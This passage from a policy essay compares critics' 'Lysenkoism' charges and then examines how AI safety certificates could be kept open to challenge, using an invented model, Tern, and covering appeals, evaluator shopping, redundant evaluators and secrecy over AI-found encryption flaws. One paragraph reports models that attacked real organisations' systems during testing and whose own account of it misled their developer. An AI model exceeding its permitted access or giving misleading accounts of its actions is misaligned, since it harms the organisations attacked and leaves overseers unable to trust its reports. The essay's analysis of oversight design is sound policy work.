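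DeSmog's *In Which Climate “Skeptics” Drop the Lysenko Bomb. No, I’m Not Kidding* (2012) gave four reasons why comparing climate science to Lysenkoism failed. Climate scientists publish in leading journals, whereas Lysenko promoted himself in Party newspapers. The United States is a democracy with free speech. Nobody was imprisoning or killing climate sceptics. And normal scientific work had discredited Lysenko but had repeatedly confirmed that humans were warming the planet. Only the last reason bears on who was right about the climate. The contrast over journals is also too simple, because Soviet and foreign scientists took Lysenko's early work on plant physiology seriously.

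Seven years later, one of the 16 signatories faced the same accusation. They had included the physicist William Happer, according to the California Academy of Sciences' *The Wall Street Journal could find only 16*. Happer joined the National Security Council in September 2018. The following March, Michael Mann and Bob Ward wrote in the Guardian that he was leading the Trump administration's "climate lysenkoism", in a passage quoted by Dakota Free Press' *Trumpism Parallels Deadly Anti-Science Practices of Soviet Agriculture* (2019). The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which they had criticised, replied with *Ignorance Is Strength, Dissent Is Stalinist*.

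The United States was still a democracy in 2019 and was not imprisoning climate scientists, so two of DeSmog's objections apply equally to Mann and Ward. Their comparison had one advantage over the earlier one, because Happer was working for the government, and without government power Lysenkoism would have been only a mistaken theory.

Medicine has had a similar exchange. Rasmussen's *Bhattacharya is the New Lysenko* compares Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, with Lysenko, and says that Bhattacharya has made the same accusation against his critics since 2021. It also blames Lysenko for millions of famine deaths, but the timing of the Soviet famines doesn't support that claim. The conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation has applied the label to the American left. Science-Based Medicine's *The Lysenko-ization of federal science takes a big step forward*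 applies it to the Trump administration's research policy, though it acknowledges that nobody has gone to prison. Saey (2026) invokes Lysenko in *Here's what happens when you put politicians in charge of science* to criticize proposed rules that would give political appointees more say over federally funded research.

Crease (2025), in *Can we compare Donald Trump’s health chief to Soviet science boss*, compares Lysenko with the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who dismissed all 17 members of a vaccine advisory committee and cancelled nearly $500 million in vaccine contracts. The comparison is more careful than most because it also lists differences. Stalin killed and imprisoned opponents, while the Trump administration has dismissed them or cut their funding. Trump won an election, and elected senators confirmed Kennedy. Some of the differences favour Lysenko, who, unlike Kennedy,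 was a scientist and whose early work seemed promising. Crease is wrong, however, that Lysenko had lost his influence by the time Stalin died in 1953. Khrushchev protected him for another decade, and leaving this out makes Lysenkoism look as if it depended on one dictator.

Crease also writes that presidents often support science that suits their political aims, and that suppressing science that doesn't is much worse. A government that pays for an official evaluation of Tern is doing the former. If it then cut off a university's funding for publishing a different result, the comparison with Lysenko would begin to fit.

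### Lysenko as a dissenter

People who accuse others of Lysenkoism usually identify with the geneticists. Lysenko, a peasant's son with little scientific training, also saw himself as an outsider, although the press supported him early. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, his career took off after *Pravda* reported on his experiments in 1927.

Lysenko kept complaining of poor support and unfair criticism as he rose, even after ten years as president of the Lenin Academy. His critics complained too, with much better reason, since several of them had lost their posts or their lives. But a reader could not have worked out which side was right about heredity just from knowing that both felt persecuted.

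Similarly, a researcher who says that officials have ignored a flaw in Tern may be right, as Vavilov was, or wrong, as Lysenko was. We can't tell which from the researcher's courage or unpopularity. Somebody else has to get access to the same version of the model, try the attack and see whether it works.

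## How could an AI certificate be kept open to challenge?

Outsiders need to be able to see how the certifier reached its verdict, repeat its tests and make it reconsider. Laws on medicines, online platforms and financial audits already provide much of this, and some AI laws have begun to copy them. Each safeguard takes time or money, and some create new risks. Hiring several evaluators helps much less if they all miss the same problems, and it does harm if the developer can pick the most lenient. The hardest case is a finding that would be dangerous to publish, as in the dispute of December 2026 over AI and cryptography.

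### Published methods and dissenting opinions

A bare verdict gives critics nothing to check. Suppose five experts assess Tern, the invented company Halden's model, and four vote to certify it because it completed only 12 of 100 break-in tasks. The fifth objects that the testers allowed one attempt at each task, although a criminal could keep trying all night. If Tern has a 12% chance of success at each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is

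1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72%.

If the certifier publishes its method and the objection, rather than only the word "pass", outsiders will know there was a doubt, and any laboratory with access to Tern can rerun the tasks with more attempts.

Since 2007, American law has required the Food and Drug Administration to publish its reviews of drugs with new active ingredients, including disagreements among its staff. In 2021 the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, although its statisticians thought the trials had not shown that it worked. The published reviews included their objections. The next year Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, reviewed the evidence itself and largely limited payment to patients in clinical trials.

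Publishing an AI test carries a risk that publishing a drug review does not, because developers can train a model on the questions. A certifier could publish the method and some sample questions, keep the rest secret, and release them once it has written new ones. Scores from different years would then be harder to compare because the questions would have changed. If the certifier also published dissenting opinions, a developer's lawyers would quote any that favoured their client.

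### Certificates that expire and reopen

Approvals can outlast the evidence for them. The EU lets some urgently needed drugs onto the market with incomplete data, but guards against this problem by approving them for one year at a time while the makers finish their trials. Under the AI Act, a supplier will have to repeat the conformity assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification, unless the supplier described the change in advance.

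An AI product may change before its certificate expires, so the certificate should also list events that reopen it. Brinsa argues that approval should cover a particular combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls. An assistant that drafts emails for a person to read is less dangerous than one that sends them itself, even if both use the same model. He would also reopen an approval if an agent that was supposed to be isolated turned out to have internet access.

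According to Brinsa, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a partner had set up the test wrongly. Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it concluded that it had trusted the models' own account too much, and that they had explained away considerable evidence that the internet was real. A certificate that relied on the July explanation would have needed reopening in September, even though the models had not changed.

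If every update reopens the certificate, a full check takes 20 business days, and Halden updates Tern every month, Tern will be under examination almost all the time. Halden might even put off a security fix to avoid another check. A short, targeted test for small changes would reduce the delay, but somebody would have to decide which changes are small. Boeing's staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system so that it would be treated as a smaller change.

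### Appeal to an outside body

A certifier that reviews its own verdict has a reputation to protect. The AI Act requires an appeal procedure against the decisions of notified bodies, but who may appeal is more important.

Suppose a certifier examines 100 faulty models and 100 safe ones. It misses 20 of the faulty models and wrongly fails 10 of the safe ones. If only developers can appeal, the appeal body will hear about the 90 models that failed and never about the 20 faulty ones that passed. If it also wrongly sides with one in ten of the developers whose faulty models failed, it will certify eight more faulty models. Letting only developers appeal therefore corrects wrongful failures but increases the number of faulty models that pass.

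Environmental law has a broader rule. Under the 1998 Aarhus Convention, which most European countries have joined, environmental groups can challenge certain permits before a court or another independent body. A similar rule for AI would let a hospital, a patients' group or a university team contest Tern's certificate. The appeal body would need the power to demand Halden's records, since Lysenko's opponents could not inspect his herd until the 1965 inquiry. It would also need a few testers of its own, because judges can't settle a disagreement about break-in tasks from written arguments alone.

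Companies would use such a right of appeal to delay their rivals' products. Charging a filing fee, or requiring appellants to present a test result or a specific flaw in the method, would discourage some of them, but either measure would also discourage small charities.

### Protection and access for outside researchers

Researchers who test a model without permission risk a lawsuit or a closed account. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it doesn't give researchers access to a model.

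The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for social networks and search engines. Researchers who study certain risks can apply to a national regulator for access to a large platform's internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, disclose their funding and be independent of commercial interests. The platform can object that access would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but the regulator decides. AI developers usually decide for themselves who gets access, so a researcher whose findings embarrassed a company has to ask that same company for access to do further work.

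A version of the platform rule for frontier models would be riskier than the original. Copying a social network's data may violate people's privacy, but anyone who copies Tern's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can run it without any safeguards. Researchers could work on the developer's computers under supervision, as many evaluators already do, but the company would then see what they were testing. The regulator would also have to turn away criminals posing as academics, and would probably turn away some honest amateurs too.

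### Employees who report faults

Employees often know about a fault first, as some of Boeing's did with MCAS, but they may be afraid to report it.

A California law signed in September 2025 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who report certain catastrophic dangers to the authorities. It also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious safety risks, so an engineer from another team who came across Halden's test logs might not be protected. In the EU, the general whistleblower protection law has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

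Protection from dismissal may not be enough for people whose savings are in the company's shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let the company threaten former employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised it. A law could void such terms.

Some reports will be mistaken or spiteful, and somebody has to investigate them all. A company worried about being reported may also share test results with fewer people or write less down, which would make later audits harder.

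### Separate control of money, accreditation and verdicts

After August 1948, the same few officials controlled Soviet biologists' jobs, research and journals, so a critic who offended them could lose all three at once. AI certification could avoid this by having one body collect the money for testing and another decide which evaluators are competent, and by letting evaluators reach verdicts without either body's approval.

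Financial auditing in the United States is partly organised this way. Since the Enron scandal, a public board has inspected the firms that audit listed companies. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund the board, so the auditors it inspects don't control its budget. The companies still choose and pay their own auditors, which is the weakest part of the system. Each EU country has a single body that accredits certifiers, and that body may not make a profit or compete with the certifiers it judges.

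Finding people without ties to the industry is also difficult in AI. Casper and colleagues report that a well-known article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the business affiliations of five of its 17 authors, one of whom was a vice president at Meta. They also cite an earlier finding that a large majority of the computer science professors studied had taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. Banning all such ties would exclude many experts, so the best available rule may be to require disclosure and a waiting period between jobs.

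Separate bodies cost more than one, and each can blame the others when something goes wrong.

### How much do extra evaluators help?

Suppose Tern has a dangerous fault, and each of three evaluators has a 20% chance of missing it. If they work independently and any of them can block the release, Tern gets through only when all three miss the fault:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or less than 1%. But evaluators read the same papers and often use the same software. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they share one blind spot, in which case they all find the fault or all miss it together. The chance that Tern gets through is then

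0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104,

which is 13 times as high. If a law makes all three use the same test, and the test is what determines whether they find the fault, the figure is 0.2. The second and third evaluators then add nothing except their fees. A regulator that wants more than one opinion should therefore let evaluators choose different methods, although their results will be harder to compare.

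A strict rule can also do harm by blocking safe models. If each of the three evaluators independently fails a safe model 10% of the time, all three will pass it with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. A rule that lets any one of them block a release would therefore stop about 27% of safe models. Some of those models might have helped hospitals find software flaws before criminals did.

The table compares four ways of combining the verdicts, assuming that the evaluators make their mistakes independently.

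| Rule for release | Faulty models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides | 20% | 10% |
| All three must pass the model | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of the three must pass it | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Any one pass is enough | 48.8% | 0.1% |

It might be better for a single failing verdict to trigger a review instead of a ban. A panel would try to reproduce the fault the evaluator reported, which is usually easier than finding it. If the panel wrongly dismissed 2% of real faults and wrongly upheld 10% of false alarms, about 2.8% of faulty models would get through and about 2.7% of safe ones would be blocked. Nobody has measured a panel's error rates for frontier models, and 2% may be too low for faults that appear only occasionally.

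### Evaluator shopping

The last row of the table shows the main objection to having several certifiers. If Halden needs only one certificate and can apply to all three evaluators, a faulty Tern will get through almost half the time, compared with 20% of the time with a single certifier. Halden can keep applying, without bribing anyone, until an evaluator makes a mistake, then announce the pass and say nothing about the failures. Over time, evaluators will also learn that strict ones get less business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many securities with the highest rating later collapsed.

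The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices makes it harder for manufacturers to shop for a lenient certifier. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must declare any earlier application that it withdrew or that another body refused. Under the AI Act, suppliers that use a notified body will likewise have to declare that they have not applied to another. These rules cover formal applications, but a company can still ask around informally about which certifier is easiest and apply there first.

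Taking the choice of auditor away from the company works better. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

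The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of random assignment. Pollution is easier to remeasure than a model's willingness to help a criminal. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of competent evaluators. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model for advanced cyberattacks, and Halden would soon know every evaluator in a pool of three.

Governments, like developers, can choose evaluators who are likely to give the answer they want. In July 1948, Soviet officials appointed 35 of Lysenko's supporters to the Lenin Academy shortly before it judged his theory. Rules for assigning evaluators should therefore bind officials as well as developers, and should stop ministers from replacing an evaluator whose answer is inconvenient.

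A single certifier would stop developers from shopping among certifiers, but each of its mistakes would affect every model. It seems safer to have several evaluators whom the developer cannot choose, with a public record of every application, than to have either a single certifier or an open market.

### The dispute over cryptography

All these safeguards depend on someone being able to read the evidence. But if an evaluator discovers that a model can break the encryption protecting hospital records, a full report would show criminals how to do it.

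*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told American officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cites unnamed sources who said all three companies had paused such research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). Anthropic had reportedly held off since October and Google since November.

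The same sources said the NSA was considering further rules. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would get a first look at important findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, from two official statements. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that they differed in tone. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both statements could be true, since a weakness can be serious before anyone can exploit it, but outsiders could not check either.

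On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. In a blog post written the day before, *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), int08h had guessed from hints and second-hand reports that the weakness affected P-256, a widely used standard, but had "no idea" how badly.

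Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, had also replied to the week's news before the joint statement appeared. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but objects to slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

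The companies cited her argument with approval. They did not mention a pause in their statement, although Reuters' sources said they had already slowed their research for weeks. On a podcast the next day, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

Altman's position is reasonable for the method of an attack but much less convincing for the verdicts on models. VandeHei writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models after NSA reviews, that nobody has explained why it keeps this quiet, and that the practice is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". He considers the government's handling of the encryption problem sensible. But officials could at least publish how many models they had refused, under what rule, and whether the developer could appeal, since none of that would help anybody break a code.

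### Proof without disclosure

Google had already tried to let outsiders check a dangerous result without seeing the details. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that a future quantum computer could break a common kind of encryption with far fewer resources than experts had thought. They withheld the circuits (the step-by-step instructions for the computer) and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces readers that a claim is true without revealing why. Goldwasser helped invent the technique in the 1980s.

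The proof certified that Google had run its secret circuit through a public checking program. The program tried the circuit on 9,024 random inputs and counted the operations it used. A circuit that gave wrong answers on even one in 1,000 inputs would have had about a one in 8,000 chance of passing.

*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's checking program to forge a valid proof of an impossible result, a circuit that used none of the most resource-intensive operations. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims survived. Trail of Bits could find the bugs because Google had published the program's code.

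Google's circuits did not stay secret for long. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, reports that the French researcher André Schrottenloher published his own circuits about two months later. They roughly matched Google's and needed fewer of the resource-intensive operations. Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, says the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days, but Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, gives the figure of about two months. Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher and wrote that announcing a secret solution is a good way to attract attention to the problem. Ivezic reports two more of Gidney's reasons, that people try harder once they know a solution exists and that they know whom to pressure for it. Gidney concluded that researchers should publish openly.

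This supports Goldwasser's view that discoveries are hard to contain, though Google's discovery was unusually easy to reconstruct because the key idea was in one of the team's earlier papers. For an AI certificate, a similar proof could in principle show that a particular version of Tern had scored 12 on a secret set of tasks, but not that the tasks were any good.

### Cleared second teams and delayed release

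A second team with security clearances could judge the tasks. It should have a different employer from the first team and start with only the claim, so that it does not copy the first team's mistakes. It would then read the secret report, try to reproduce the result and publish a short verdict, including any dissent. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the US government, has done similar work on nuclear weapons. In 2006 it reviewed secret data on how plutonium ages and concluded publicly that the cores of most American warheads would last at least 100 years, which weakened the case for quickly building new ones.

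The government that grants a clearance can also withdraw it. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his in 1954, after he opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. If the NSA chose the second team, held the evidence and saw every finding first, it would have the combined control that separate bodies are meant to prevent.

The agency's record in cryptography gives reasons both to trust it and to check it. In the 1970s critics suspected that it had weakened an American encryption standard that IBM was designing. Around 1990 researchers discovered a powerful new attack and found that the standard resisted it unusually well. One of IBM's designers later confirmed that the team had known of the attack and had kept it secret after talking to the NSA. But in 2006 the government approved a random-number generator, and a year later two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose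 its constants could have built in a way to predict its output. Officials did not advise against using it until 2013, after leaked NSA documents added to the suspicion. In both cases outsiders could investigate because the standard was public.

Delayed release would eventually make the evidence public. Trail of Bits describes the usual practice for software flaws as publishing the details 30 days after a fix becomes available. Encryption takes much longer to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems to the new encryption standards in the first half of 2027, and a hospital with old equipment may need years. Even then, a criminal who has stored encrypted messages could read them once the method came out. Officials can meanwhile tell people what to do without telling them why, as the NSA did when it urged a faster change to the new standards.

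To stop a delay from becoming permanent, the researchers could deposit the full finding with an outside body and publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anybody altered the file. The finding would be published on a fixed date unless the outside body approved and announced an extension. US secrecy orders on patents have a time limit but no such outside check. Under a 1951 law, they last a year, and the patent office renews them when the agency that requested them says secrecy is still necessary. More than 5,000 are in force.
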